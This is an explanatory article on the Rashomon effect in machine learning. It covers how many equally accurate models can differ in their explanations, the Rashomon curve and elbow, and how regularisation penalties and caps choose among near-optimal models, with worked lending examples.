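# The Rashomon curve: equally accurate models, their explanations, and what regularisation changes

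## What the Rashomon set is

In machine learning, the Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model, among those a learning method may choose from, whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. Two models in the set can make nearly the same predictions while relying on different inputs, so an explanation of one may not hold for the other. This matters to anyone who uses a trained model to find reasons, such as a bank that must justify refusing a loan or a medical team looking for risk factors. The Rashomon curve is a plot of the lowest achievable error against the relative size of the set as the range of permitted models grows. Regularisation, a penalty or constraint in the training procedure, affects which of the similarly accurate models training produces.

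### Breiman and the multiplicity of good models

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Leo Breiman borrowed it in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) for cases where "a multitude of different descriptions" of the data have about the same minimum error rate.

The two cultures were camps within statistics, data modellers and algorithmic modellers. Data modellers assume a form for the process that generated the data, such as a linear equation with random noise, and draw conclusions from the fitted coefficients. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts. Breiman counted himself among the algorithmic modellers, a group he estimated at 2% of statisticians. The Rashomon effect was part of his case against data modelling, because if several equations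 fit equally well, the coefficients of any one of them are weak evidence about the process that generated the data.

His main example is finding the best linear equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the equations come within 1% of the lowest residual sum of squares (the total squared gap between predictions and outcomes). He wrote out three such equations as an illustration. They use 14 different variables between them, and the only one that appears twice has a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

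Other kinds of model behaved the same way. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, he found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

Finite data make this hard to avoid. If a model with a true error rate of 10% is tested on 1,000 new cases, chance typically moves the measured rate by about one percentage point. A second model that does half a point better on that sample has got five more cases right, and another sample could easily reverse the order. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue that the effect occurs for many real data sets. They focus on noisy problems with tabular data.

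D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, observed that the problem had grown over the previous decade even as prediction improved. Gains in vision and language came from searching ever larger families of models, which contain more ways to predict well, some of them bizarre. A model could therefore predict nature's outputs more accurately without reproducing the process behind them.

Breiman also believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and that getting the best predictions therefore means accepting a model nobody can understand. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) uses his Rashomon effect to argue that the conflict disappears where many models are equally good. This argument is strongest for the noisy tabular problems that Rudin and her colleagues study, and it does not show that every image classifier has an equally accurate alternative simple enough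 to fit on a page.

### Hypothesis space, loss and regularisation

A hypothesis space is the collection of models a learning method may choose from, such as all decision trees of depth four. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends at a leaf, which gives a prediction. These spaces are large. With only ten yes-or-no features, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth at most four, according to a count cited in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022).

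A loss function measures how bad a single prediction is. The simplest assigns 1 to a wrong class and 0 to a right one; regression commonly uses the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A model's empirical risk is its average loss on the training data. Its true risk is its average loss over all cases from the same source, which can only be estimated.

Training often minimises something more than empirical risk. Regularisation adds a penalty or constraint that favours some models over others that fit equally well. Xin and her colleagues minimise

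error on the training data + λ × number of leaves,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.005, an extra leaf pays for itself only if it corrects more than 0.5% of the training cases. A tree with eight leaves and 10% error then scores 0.14 and loses to a tree with four leaves and 11% error, which scores 0.13.

In linear equations the penalty usually increases with the size of the weights. Suppose two inputs are almost copies of each other. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 then give almost the same predictions. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it equals 4, 4 and 2 respectively, so training settles near weights of 1 and 1. A hard constraint, such as a limit on a tree's depth, removes models from the hypothesis space, whereas a penalty only changes how the models in that space are ranked.

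### The definition, with five models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a definition that several later papers follow. For a hypothesis space F, the Rashomon set contains

all f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + θ,

where L is the empirical risk and f_best is the model in F with the lowest empirical risk. The tolerance θ, which they named the Rashomon parameter, is zero or larger.

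Imagine a hypothesis space of just five models that predict whether borrowers will default.

| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| B | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| C | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| D | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| E | 15.0% | 15.5% |

Model A has the lowest training error. When θ is one percentage point, the cut-off is 11.0% and the set contains A, B and C. When θ is two points, the cut-off is 12.0% and the set also includes D. Model E is included only once θ reaches five points, when the set covers the whole space. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the space inside the set, which is three fifths when θ is one point and four fifths when it is two.

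The data do not determine θ. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats the choice as dependent on the application, and *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1–3% drop in accuracy as typical. A lender who would lose significant money from a half-point drop in accuracy should set θ lower than a researcher exploring what a data set can support. Under the definition, two models with different structures but identical predictions count as separate members of the set.

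### Choices that change membership

Papers define the Rashomon set in different ways, partly because they measure fit on different data. Semenova and her colleagues use training loss. D'Amour notes that practitioners now usually measure fit as accuracy on a randomly held-out test set, and *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a paper on scene understanding, uses loss on a validation set, which is also held out from training. In the table, model B has the lowest test error, at 12.1%, so a tolerance of one percentage point gives a set of B, C and D. Model A, which does best on the training data, is excluded, presumably because it has fitted some of the noise in that data.

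The set also depends on which model the tolerance is measured from. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a reference model fixed in advance, for instance a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict the severity of injuries. Fixing it beforehand simplifies the theory because the benchmark does not shift with the sample. If model D is the rule our lender already has, a one-point tolerance on training error reaches 12.8%, and the set is A, B, C and D. A reference model from the same space cannot have a lower error than the best model, so at equal tolerance its set always contains the best model's set.

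The parameter θ is an absolute tolerance, added to the lowest error. Xin and her colleagues use a relative tolerance, accepting any tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times that of the reference. In the table, a 5% relative tolerance gives a cut-off of 10.5%, which admits A and B, while a 10% tolerance gives 11.0%, the same as a θ of one percentage point. The two forms can give quite different cut-offs when errors are small. If the best model had 2% error, a θ of one point would give a cut-off of 3.0%, but a 10% relative tolerance would give only 2.2%. If the best model had no error, a relative tolerance on plain error would exclude every model that made a mistake. Xin and her colleagues avoid this problem because their objective includes a penalty on leaves. Every tree has at least one leaf, so the objective is never zero.

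(Fisher and her co-authors use "relative" and "absolute" in another sense. Their relative threshold moves with the reference model's loss, and their absolute threshold is a fixed ceiling on loss. Semenova and her colleagues have a set of the fixed-ceiling kind as well, under the name "anchored". A ceiling below the best achievable loss leaves it empty.)

The definition can include a penalty. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* applies the tolerance to loss plus penalty, which reduces to the plain version when the penalty weight λ is 0. A large tree with excellent accuracy can belong to the plain set but fall outside the penalised one solely because of its size.

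The word "empirical" is also ambiguous. Fisher, Semenova and their co-authors call a Rashomon set empirical when it is defined on a sample of data rather than on the whole population. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the word for the good models that have actually been found, usually by retraining from different random starts, because finding all of them is computationally infeasible. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) takes this second approach, with pools of 100 trained neural networks. Such a pool shows the models that one training procedure tends to reach, so it can miss whole regions of the Rashomon set.

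For small decision trees, the Rashomon set can be listed in full. The method of Xin and her colleagues first finds the optimal tree and sets the cut-off from it. It then grows trees piece by piece and calculates what each unfinished tree's objective would be if every unfinished part classified as well as the data permit. If even that value exceeds the cut-off, the method discards the unfinished tree and everything that could grow from it. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, the method found 10¹² trees within 15% of the optimum, with a penalty of 0.005 per leaf. In their experiments, random forests, which also generate many trees, did not sample the set effectively.

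### Why it is not a flat minimum

A flat minimum is a connected region of parameter space around one solution where the loss barely changes. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights of a neural network. A flat minimum contains many models with nearly equal loss, and Semenova and her colleagues treat one common formal version of flatness as a special case of a Rashomon set. The Rashomon set is broader in two ways.

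The Rashomon set need not be connected. It can include models from several narrow valleys that are far apart, as long as the loss at the bottom of each is low enough, and these models may work quite differently. The space of models need not be continuous either. Flatness has no meaning for decision trees because they have no gradient, yet the five-model example above still has a Rashomon set.

Different parameter settings can also produce the same function. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their weights, does not change a network's outputs, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent settings. Semenova and her colleagues define their set over functions, although they sometimes measure volume in parameter space because it is easier to compute.

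The contrast is less sharp for large neural networks. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) reviews work that found paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained solutions, and a proof that the minima form one connected surface when there are enough parameters. These results are about particular networks, and the definition of a Rashomon set does not require its models to be connected. Models at the two ends of such a path may still differ in robustness or interpretability.

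### Causes of multiplicity

Parikh's manuscript, a synthesis of existing literature, sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones, mainly by what would make them go away.

Small samples and noise are statistical causes of large Rashomon sets. A standard result bounds the gap between empirical and true risk by a quantity proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of cases and d measures the flexibility of the hypothesis space. Models whose risks differ by less than this gap are indistinguishable, and halving the gap takes four times the data. Noise makes measured loss vary more from sample to sample, which makes complex models do worse on new data. Practitioners then switch to simpler families, in which a larger share of the models tends to be nearly optimal.

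Even with infinite data, a Rashomon set with a fixed θ above zero does not shrink to a single model, because models truly within θ of the best remain in the set. Parikh writes that statistical multiplicity vanishes with infinite data, which is right about the uncertainty over which model is best.

More data of the same kind cannot remove the structural causes of the Rashomon effect. Some loss functions have several equally low minima. In other problems, the variable that would distinguish between the models was never measured. Observational data can be equally compatible with X causing Y and Y causing Z, and with Y causing both X and Z, although intervening on X would have different effects in the two cases. Econometricians speak of partial identification when the data can narrow a quantity to a range but never to a point, and Parikh regards this as a Rashomon effect with the tolerance set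 to zero. New measurements or experiments can resolve the ambiguity, as can assumptions that the existing data cannot test.

Procedural causes come from the people who build the model and the algorithm they use. Random starting weights, the order of the training examples and early stopping lead to different results. D'Amour and 39 colleagues trained copies of image classifiers, medical imaging systems, language systems and clinical risk predictors, usually changing only the random starting weights. The copies scored almost the same on the test set. On "stress tests", which checked the effects of things like pixelated images, a change of camera or the gender of pronouns, their scores varied substantially more, sometimes by an order of magnitude.

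Strictly, these are only causes of getting different models. The Rashomon set exists even if a perfect optimiser always returns the same member of it, though we would not see the others.

Parikh also lists regularisation among the procedural causes. A restriction that excludes the best model can leave a range of equally good approximations, while one that keeps the best model and excludes poor alternatives can shrink the set. Practitioners seldom know in advance which kind of restriction they are imposing.

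The size of the set is also a poor measure of disagreement. In a paper under peer review, Apicella and colleagues varied the sources of randomness one at a time. Varying the starting weights often produced smaller sets than varying the data order, but more disagreement between the predictions.

### Attributions

An attribution assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. Three kinds recur in this literature, and a toy credit model can illustrate them. The model computes the score 3a + 2b + ab from two features, a and b, so an applicant with a = 2 and b = 1 scores 10.

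The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. For this applicant, the rate is 3 + b = 4 for feature a and 2 + a = 4 for feature b, so the features matter equally by this measure.

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from a baseline, here a = 0 and b = 0 with a score of 0, and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order. Switching a adds 6 to the score if it comes first and 8 if it comes after b, an average of 7. Switching b adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes after a, an average of 3. The two attributions sum to the applicant's score of 10. In practice, the baseline is usually an average over many real cases, and software often has to approximate the attributions.

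Permutation importance concerns accuracy over a whole data set, so it is an attribution only in a loose sense. It measures how much worse a model does when a feature's values are shuffled among the cases, which breaks the feature's connection with the outcome. Fisher and colleagues take the ratio of the loss after shuffling to the loss before. If the credit model's average squared error rises from 5 to 10 when a is shuffled, its reliance on a is 2. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling the feature leaves the loss unchanged. Breiman's earlier version used one random shuffle, while Fisher and colleagues average over all possible pairings of cases.

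So a and b are equally important by gradient, while a is much more important by SHAP, and both results are correct for the same function. The gradient describes a small change at the applicant's position, while SHAP describes the whole distance from a baseline. Anyone comparing explanations across models therefore has to use the same method for each, or differences between methods will look like differences between models.

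### Two questions an explanation may answer

Suppose model A in the lending example uses income and ignores length of employment, and model B does the reverse. An attribution that gives employment a score of zero in model A is faithful, meaning it reflects what the model computes. But concluding that employment has no bearing on default would be a mistake, because model B does nearly as well by using it.

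What a model uses is a separate question from what the data support. A rejected applicant who wants to know why needs the answer for the model that rejected her, and the existence of model B doesn't change that answer. A researcher studying the causes of default cares little about model A itself. Breiman called it a truism, though one his colleagues kept forgetting, that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's.

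To learn what the data support, one has to look across the set. Fisher and colleagues find the lowest and highest reliance on a variable among all the well-performing models, a range they named model class reliance. If even the lowest value is high, every good model in the hypothesis space relies heavily on the variable. This result still concerns only prediction within one hypothesis space. Fisher and colleagues say only that one "may hope" some good models work the way the data-generating process does, and an unrecorded variable can mean that none of them do.

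Breiman's remedy was to average many competing models, which stabilises the predictions and often improves them. D'Amour doubts that this settles questions of explanation, because averaging contradictory causal accounts that fit the data equally well rarely gives the right one. In his group's experiments, the average sometimes did worse on stress tests than the best single model in it. He would prefer that practitioners state their requirements more precisely, build subject knowledge into their models as constraints, and collect better data.

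## The Rashomon curve and how regularisation moves along it

The kind of constraint D'Amour recommends changes the hypothesis space, and with it the Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues introduced the Rashomon curve to track such changes across a series of growing hypothesis spaces. Each point on the curve represents a whole hypothesis space, so swapping one model for another within the same Rashomon set does not move the point.

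### The ratio as a probability

We could find the Rashomon ratio for the five lending models by counting. Most hypothesis spaces contain too many models to count, and many are infinite. For example, a weight in a linear equation can take any value. Semenova and her colleagues therefore use a prior, which is a probability distribution over the models in the space, and define the ratio as the probability that a model drawn from it is in the Rashomon set. When the prior is uniform over a finite space, this is the fraction of models that are in the set, as before. When the prior is uniform over weights, the ratio is the volume of the set divided by the volume of the space, which must be finite.

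The paper proposes the ratio as a gauge of how simple a learning problem is. When a large share of the models is good, there is a better chance of finding a good one that is also short or fair. The paper makes this precise with a deliberately artificial case, in which a small space of m models is a random sample from a larger one. If a fraction r of the larger space is good, each draw misses the good models with probability 1 − r, so all m draws miss with probability at most (1 − r)^m.

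Semenova, Rudin and Parr calculate in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), the peer-reviewed successor to the 2019 preprint, that with 100,000 simple models a ratio of 0.0053% is enough for a guarantee that holds 99% of the time. The preprint's figure for the same case was 0.00000005%, about 100,000 times too low by its own formula. "Good" here means low true risk, so nobody can check the condition directly. Simple models are also not a random sample of complex ones, but Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that they are often spread widely enough for the reasoning to carry over. For example, step functions such as trees can approximate smooth functions.

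### Building the curve point by point

A Rashomon curve compares a series of hypothesis spaces, each containing the one before, such as trees of depth one, two and three. Each space contributes one point, with its lowest empirical risk on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its Rashomon ratio on the vertical. A line joins the points, and θ is the same for every space.

The linear equation with two nearly identical inputs, which illustrated regularisation earlier, is small enough to calculate. Make the inputs exact copies, and suppose that the right answer is always twice the input. Only the sum of the two weights then matters, and in suitable units the empirical risk is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Let each hypothesis space contain every pair of weights whose squares add up to at most c. On a graph of w₁ against w₂ this is a disc, and the Rashomon set is the part of the disc inside a diagonal strip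 around the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. With θ = 0.5, the results are:

| Cap on the sum of squared weights (c) | Lowest risk | Rashomon ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 0 | 21% |
| 100 | 0 | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.64% |

Down the table, the risk falls from 1.67 to 0 while the ratio stays between about 7% and 21%. The risk then stays at 0 while the ratio falls to about a thirtieth of its peak. On a plot, the series looks roughly like the Greek capital Γ. It starts at the right-hand end of the horizontal bar, moves left as the risk falls, and then turns down the vertical stroke.

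The ratio falls on the vertical stroke because the space grows faster than the set of good models in it. The area of the disc grows with the square of its radius, while the strip only gets longer. The Rashomon set itself is still growing at this stage, and each set contains the one before. This containment can fail on the horizontal bar, where the cut-off drops with the lowest risk, although Semenova and her colleagues write as if it held all along the curve. For example, the best model under a cap of 0.25 has a risk of 1.67, which is above the cut-off of 0.84 under a cap of 1, so the later set excludes it.

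A data set may show only one of the two strokes. If a single yes-or-no question separates the classes, even the smallest hypothesis space has low risk, so only the vertical stroke appears. If the largest space still fits poorly, only the horizontal bar appears.

The corner of the Γ is the Rashomon elbow. Semenova and her colleagues define it as the hypothesis space with the highest ratio among those whose lowest risk is about equal to that of the largest space. In the table it is the space with a cap of 4. The analyst has to decide how close counts as "about equal". One alternative they suggest is the point farthest from a straight line between the two ends of the curve.

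When the ratio is hard to compute, they also suggest a shortcut that doesn't use it, which is to start with the largest space, shrink it step by step, and stop just before the risk jumps. Because the ratio falls all the way down the vertical stroke, the elbow is in effect the smallest space that fits the training data about as well as the largest, so knowing the ratio helps little in finding it.

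### Experiments on 52 data sets

The evidence for the curve and the elbow is in the 2019 preprint. The main text of the 2022 version has the ratio and a comparison of five algorithms, but no curve.

For classification, Semenova and colleagues took 38 data sets from the public UCI repository and turned each into a two-class problem. Most had 15 to 25 features. The nested spaces consisted of full decision trees of depth one to seven, and θ was five percentage points of error above the best tree at each depth.

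Drawing trees at random and counting the good ones works only when good ones are common. Estimating a ratio to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 draws, and ratios far below one percentage point need far more. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which draws from a region where good models are common and then corrects for that bias. They chose each tree's questions at random but used the training data to set the prediction at each leaf. A tree of depth D has 2^D leaves, and random labels would match those predictions with probability (1/2)^(2^D), so they gave each sampled tree that weight. They split each data set into training and test parts in five or ten ways, called folds, and sampled 250,000 trees at every depth for each fold.

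All 38 curves had all or part of the Γ shape. Most were complete, but a few, such as Credit Card, had only the vertical stroke. Other values of θ gave the same general shape. The elbow was at depth four for the Monks-1 data set, three for Skin Segmentation and one for Nursery-2.

To see whether the elbow is a good choice of model family, the authors compared training and test error at each depth. In some data sets, the gap between the two is smaller at the elbow than in the larger spaces. On Column 2C, for example, trees overfit from depth four onwards. In other data sets, the gap is about the same at every depth, or large at every depth. The authors conclude that choosing the elbow either helps or makes no difference. This would be useful because finding the elbow requires only training data, whereas the usual ways of choosing a model family need held-out data. But they reached this conclusion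 by sorting plots into groups, and they say that the ideal pattern appeared "largely, but not universally".

The 14 regression data sets are weaker evidence. The preprint reduces each one to three features and fits polynomials of degree one to eight using ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. For ridge regression, a closed formula gives the volume of the Rashomon set, and the preprint plots that volume instead of the ratio, with θ set at a tenth of the lowest loss. Elsewhere it warns that volume may be uninformative when spaces differ greatly in complexity, as these do. A polynomial in three variables has up to four coefficients at degree one and up to 165 at degree eight, and comparing volumes across such different numbers of dimensions is like comparing a length with an area.

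### How much of the drop comes from the sampling

Much of the vertical drop in the tree experiments comes from the sampling weights. An estimated ratio is the weight of one tree multiplied by the share of sampled trees that qualify, so it can't exceed the weight. The weight is 1/4 at depth one, 1/65,536 at depth four, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at depth five, 5 × 10⁻²⁰ at depth six and 3 × 10⁻³⁹ at depth seven. With 250,000 trees per fold and at most ten folds, the smallest nonzero estimate is the weight divided by 2.5 million. Any nonzero estimate at depth five is therefore higher than any possible estimate at depth six, whatever the data.

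The same ceiling helps make the top of the Γ look level. The ceiling halves 14 times between depths one and four, and 126 times between depths one and seven, so the first four depths take up about a ninth of the plot's height.

The true ratios at large depths are probably much higher. For each arrangement of questions, the method considers only one set of leaf labels, although other sets could be equally accurate. Changing the label of a leaf that no training case reaches doesn't affect the training error. A tree with 20 empty leaves therefore represents at least a million equally accurate trees, but the sampler counts only one. Trees of depth seven have 128 leaves, and several of the data sets have fewer than 200 cases.

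The lowest risk at each depth is also an estimate, because it is the error of the best tree in a sample of trees with randomly chosen questions. CART, a standard method that picks each question to fit the data, sometimes beat the best sampled tree. Redrawing the curves with CART's error in those cases tilted some of the vertical strokes, as on Car Evaluation, because the risk was still falling with depth.

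The two-weight example has the Γ shape without any sampling, so the shape is not merely an artefact of sampling. But a count of 38 out of 38 is weaker evidence because the method would have produced a steep drop from almost any data.

### Regularisation as a smaller hypothesis space

In an appendix to both versions, Semenova and her colleagues treat each strength of regularisation as a soft constraint on the hypothesis space, which can be converted into a hard constraint. They expect restricting the space to raise the Rashomon ratio, partly because a smaller space makes the denominator smaller. The best remaining model also tends to have a higher empirical risk, which raises the cut-off and lets more models in.

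The lending example shows both effects. With θ at one percentage point, the ratio was three fifths. A constraint that rules out model E raises it to three quarters. A constraint that rules out A and B leaves C as the best model, which moves the cut-off from 11.0% to 11.9% and lets in D, for a ratio of two thirds. But a constraint that rules out only A lowers the ratio to one half, because only B and C are then within a percentage point of the best. The claim that the ratio will "typically" be larger or equal therefore needs its qualifier.

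They do not prove that a penalty is equivalent to a hard constraint, but one direction has a short proof. Suppose a model minimises risk + λ × complexity, and let c be its complexity. If another model with complexity of at most c had a lower risk, its total would also be lower, which contradicts the assumption. So the penalised model also has the lowest risk among models with complexity of at most c. This is true for any kind of model. A larger λ never leads to a more complex solution, so stronger penalties correspond to smaller, nested spaces.

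Converting a cap into a penalty requires more assumptions. If risk and complexity are both convex functions of the weights (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), the lowest achievable risk falls more and more slowly as the cap loosens. Under mild conditions, the rate of that fall at a given cap equals the λ that produces the same model. In the two-weight example, a cap of 1 corresponds to a λ of about 0.83, and both give weights of about 0.71 each. The equivalence holds only for the best model and not for nearly best ones, because a cap treats all models under it alike, while a penalty still favours smaller weights.

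On the vertical stroke, lowering the cap from 10,000 to 4 raises the ratio from 0.64% to 21%, and the lowest risk stays at zero. Lowering the cap further, to 1, moves the space onto the horizontal bar and raises that risk to 0.34.

A penalty doesn't climb the vertical stroke as gradually as a cap does. Caps of 4, 100 and 10,000 all allow a perfect fit, so each corresponds to a λ of zero. Even a very small positive λ gives weights just below 1 and 1, the smallest weights that fit perfectly. With λ = 0.1, both weights are about 0.95, the risk is 0.009 and the matching cap is 1.8. A weak penalty therefore gives a point near the elbow. Real strokes are rarely perfectly vertical, though, and where the risk still falls slightly as the space grows, weak penalties can correspond to points along the stroke.

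The penalised model in this example also belongs to the Rashomon set of every larger space in the table, so we can describe the same training run either as a move along the curve to a smaller space or as a choice of one model from the set of a larger space.

### Where penalties and caps come apart

Without convexity, a cap can produce a solution that no penalty will produce. Suppose the best tree with two leaves has an error of 30%, the best with three leaves has 29%, and the best with four has 10%. A cap of three leaves gives the 29% tree. With a penalty of λ per leaf, that tree has a lower penalised error than the two-leaf tree only if λ is below one percentage point, and a lower one than the four-leaf tree only if λ is above 19 points, so no value of λ gives the three-leaf tree.

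The same can happen with neural networks, whose loss is not a convex function of their weights. The short proof above also starts from a model that minimises risk plus penalty, but network training follows the slope of the loss downhill and may stop at a model that doesn't. The penalty then influences which solution training reaches, but there may be no cap under which that solution is the best.

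Another problem is that a network's weights can shrink without changing its classifications. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive signals on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In a two-layer network of this kind without constant terms, halving every weight divides every output by four but does not change which class has the highest output. If risk is the share of inputs classified wrongly, a cap on the size of the weights therefore excludes no classifier. Every space in the series then contains the same classifiers, and the curve shrinks to a single point. A cap does matter when the loss also depends on how confident the network is.

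Limiting the number of layers or neurons can give properly nested spaces, but a penalty on weights limits neither. The published curves are for trees and polynomials, so they don't show what a large network's curve would look like.

### What a large or small ratio means

In their 2022 paper, Semenova and colleagues compared the ratio with the performance of five common algorithms on the 38 classification data sets. The algorithms ranged from logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of the features, to random forests, which combine many trees. The researchers estimated the ratio for trees of depth seven, as a stand-in for the combined hypothesis space of all five algorithms. Where the ratio was large, the algorithms' training accuracies were within about five percentage points of one another, and training and test accuracy also differed by no more than about five points.

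The converse failed on Banknote and on the task of telling handwritten fours from nines, where the algorithms were accurate and generalised well although the ratio was tiny. For the handwritten digits, the ratio was too small to measure. The paper's explanation is that the ratio is only one influence on generalisation, along with the amount of data, and that it can look artificially small when the hypothesis space is badly chosen.

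A "large" ratio in these experiments is around 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸%, some 34 orders of magnitude below the 0.0053% that would guarantee a good model among 100,000 simple ones. Even if the sampler underestimates the ratio, the experiments cannot confirm that the theorem's condition holds. They show that the estimated ratio correlates with similar performance.

The highest ratio shown, for Credit Card, is 2.9387 × 10⁻³⁷%. This equals the weight of a single tree of depth seven, to the digits given, so every tree in the sample must have been within five points of the best. This is probably because most card holders in the data did not default, so a tree with random questions does nearly as well as any other by predicting "no default" at almost every leaf. A large ratio can therefore mean there is little to learn from the features.

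The preprint by Semenova and colleagues gives practical advice that can be followed without computing a ratio. If several different algorithms perform alike and generalise well, the problem is probably on the vertical stroke, and it is worth looking for a simpler model. If their performance differs, a larger hypothesis space may help. Semenova and colleagues place the prediction of criminal reoffending on the vertical stroke, because very sparse models match complicated ones on that problem. They thought that ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, was still on the horizontal bar in 2019. The test is suggestive at best, because algorithms can also perform similarly when the ratio is small.

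### Parameters, features and the pattern ratio

The ratio depends on how one describes the models. Take a rule that approves a loan when a score between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold, and suppose the good thresholds run from 0 to 0.04, which is 4% of the space. If the software stores the square root of the threshold instead, the same rules run from 0 to 0.2 and take up 20%. Each number is correct for a different prior, so comparing the ratios of two spaces means little unless their priors are comparable.

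The features in the data also matter. Semenova and her colleagues tested this on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which have 30 features, about six of them important. As they removed the least relevant features, the ratio rose to a peak at around six and then fell. Adding random noise features to those six lowered it, because the space grew and the set of good trees did not. Adding copies of important features raised it, since more trees could then do well. (Elsewhere in both versions, the authors say that highly correlated features make the ratio artificially small. Their own experiment with exact copies found the opposite.)

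Their answer to the problem of parameterisation is the pattern Rashomon ratio. A pattern is the list of predictions that a model makes on the training cases. The pattern ratio is

number of distinct patterns from models in the Rashomon set ÷ number of distinct patterns from all models in the space.

A model that uses both age in years and age in days can split the weight between them in infinitely many ways, but all the splits that give the same predictions count as one pattern. Trees that differ only in the labels of empty leaves also count as one pattern. Any number of models whose decision boundary leaves all the data on one side add at most two patterns, all yes and all no.

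The pattern ratio also has a known limit. Once a hypothesis space is flexible enough to produce every possible pattern, n training cases give 2^n patterns, and the good ones are those with at most θn errors. With 20 cases and a θ of 5%, a good pattern can have at most one error, so 21 of the 1,048,576 patterns are good, or 0.002%. Enlarging the space further does not change this ratio. The ordinary ratio has no such general limit and may approach zero or settle at a higher value, depending on the data.

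The pattern ratio discards too much information for questions about explanations. It counts two models as a single pattern if they agree on every borrower in the training data, even if one uses income and the other uses length of employment. Such models have different attributions and may disagree about the next applicant. The published tree curves use the ordinary ratio, which counts such models separately.

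### Noise and the choice of space

Noisy labels can enlarge the Rashomon set even when the hypothesis space stays the same. Semenova and colleagues considered flipping each label with a probability ρ below one half. A model with true error L then has an expected error of

(1 − 2ρ)L + ρ,

so all differences between models shrink by the factor 1 − 2ρ. If ρ is 10%, models with errors of 10% and 16% move to 18% and 22.8%, and the gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 4.8. With a tolerance of five points, the worse model now belongs to the set. No model that was in the set drops out, although there may be none just outside it to come in.

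The effect of noise in the features is less predictable. Consider a threshold that separates two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. In numerical calculations, the Rashomon set is smallest when the two centres are about two standard deviations apart, and it grows if they move closer together or further apart. This is a conjecture because it has no complete proof.

In both cases the space stays fixed and its point on the plot moves. Parikh describes a different response to noise, in which practitioners switch to simpler families. This moves them along the curve, from the lower part of the vertical stroke towards the elbow.

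### Attacks and robust training

An attack on a single model does not change its hypothesis space, so it is not a move along the curve. According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a diverse enough Rashomon set contains near-optimal models that remain accurate under an attack aimed at one member. Replacing the targeted model with one of these is a move within the set.

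Semenova and colleagues come closest to discussing robust training in a remark about future work. They suggest that adding noise to training data or slightly blurring training images, which practitioners sometimes do to make a classifier more robust, may flatten the loss and so enlarge the Rashomon set. They leave open whether it raises the Rashomon ratio. If it does, it still differs from choosing a smaller hypothesis space. Changing the training data changes every model's empirical risk, so the same series of hypothesis spaces would have a new curve.

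## How a penalty selects one model within the set

A penalty can leave a model almost as accurate as before while changing which inputs it uses. In a linear regression with two features, we can calculate exactly how far the weights move and how much accuracy the model loses. Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers have to train models and compare them.

### Two features that nearly coincide

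Let x₁ be a borrower's salary and x₂ her monthly bank deposits, both rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. Their correlation is 0.98. The target is simply x₁ + x₂, which has a variance of 3.96, so the best weights are (1, 1) and give no error. Any other weights give an average squared error of

(1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + 1.96(1 − w₁)(1 − w₂).

The weights (2, 0) use only salary, and the weights (0, 2) use only deposits. Both models have an error of 1 + 1 − 1.96 = 0.04, which is about 1% of the target's variance. A Rashomon set with θ = 0.04 therefore contains both of them as well as the best model.

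Now suppose the lender distrusts the salaries that applicants declare, and adds a penalty of λw₁² to the error. The penalty doesn't involve w₂, so for any given w₁ training picks the w₂ with the lowest error:

w₂ = 1 + 0.98(1 − w₁).

Deposits take over 98% of whatever weight salary loses. Putting this back into the error leaves an excess over the best model of

0.0396(1 − w₁)²,

where 0.0396 is 1 − 0.98². Minimising the excess plus λw₁² then gives

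w₁ = 0.0396 / (0.0396 + λ).

| λ | Salary weight | Deposits weight | Excess error | Share of target variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.0044 | 0.9 | 1.098 | 0.0004 | 0.01% |
| 0.0396 | 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.0099 | 0.25% |
| 0.3564 | 0.1 | 1.882 | 0.0321 | 0.81% |
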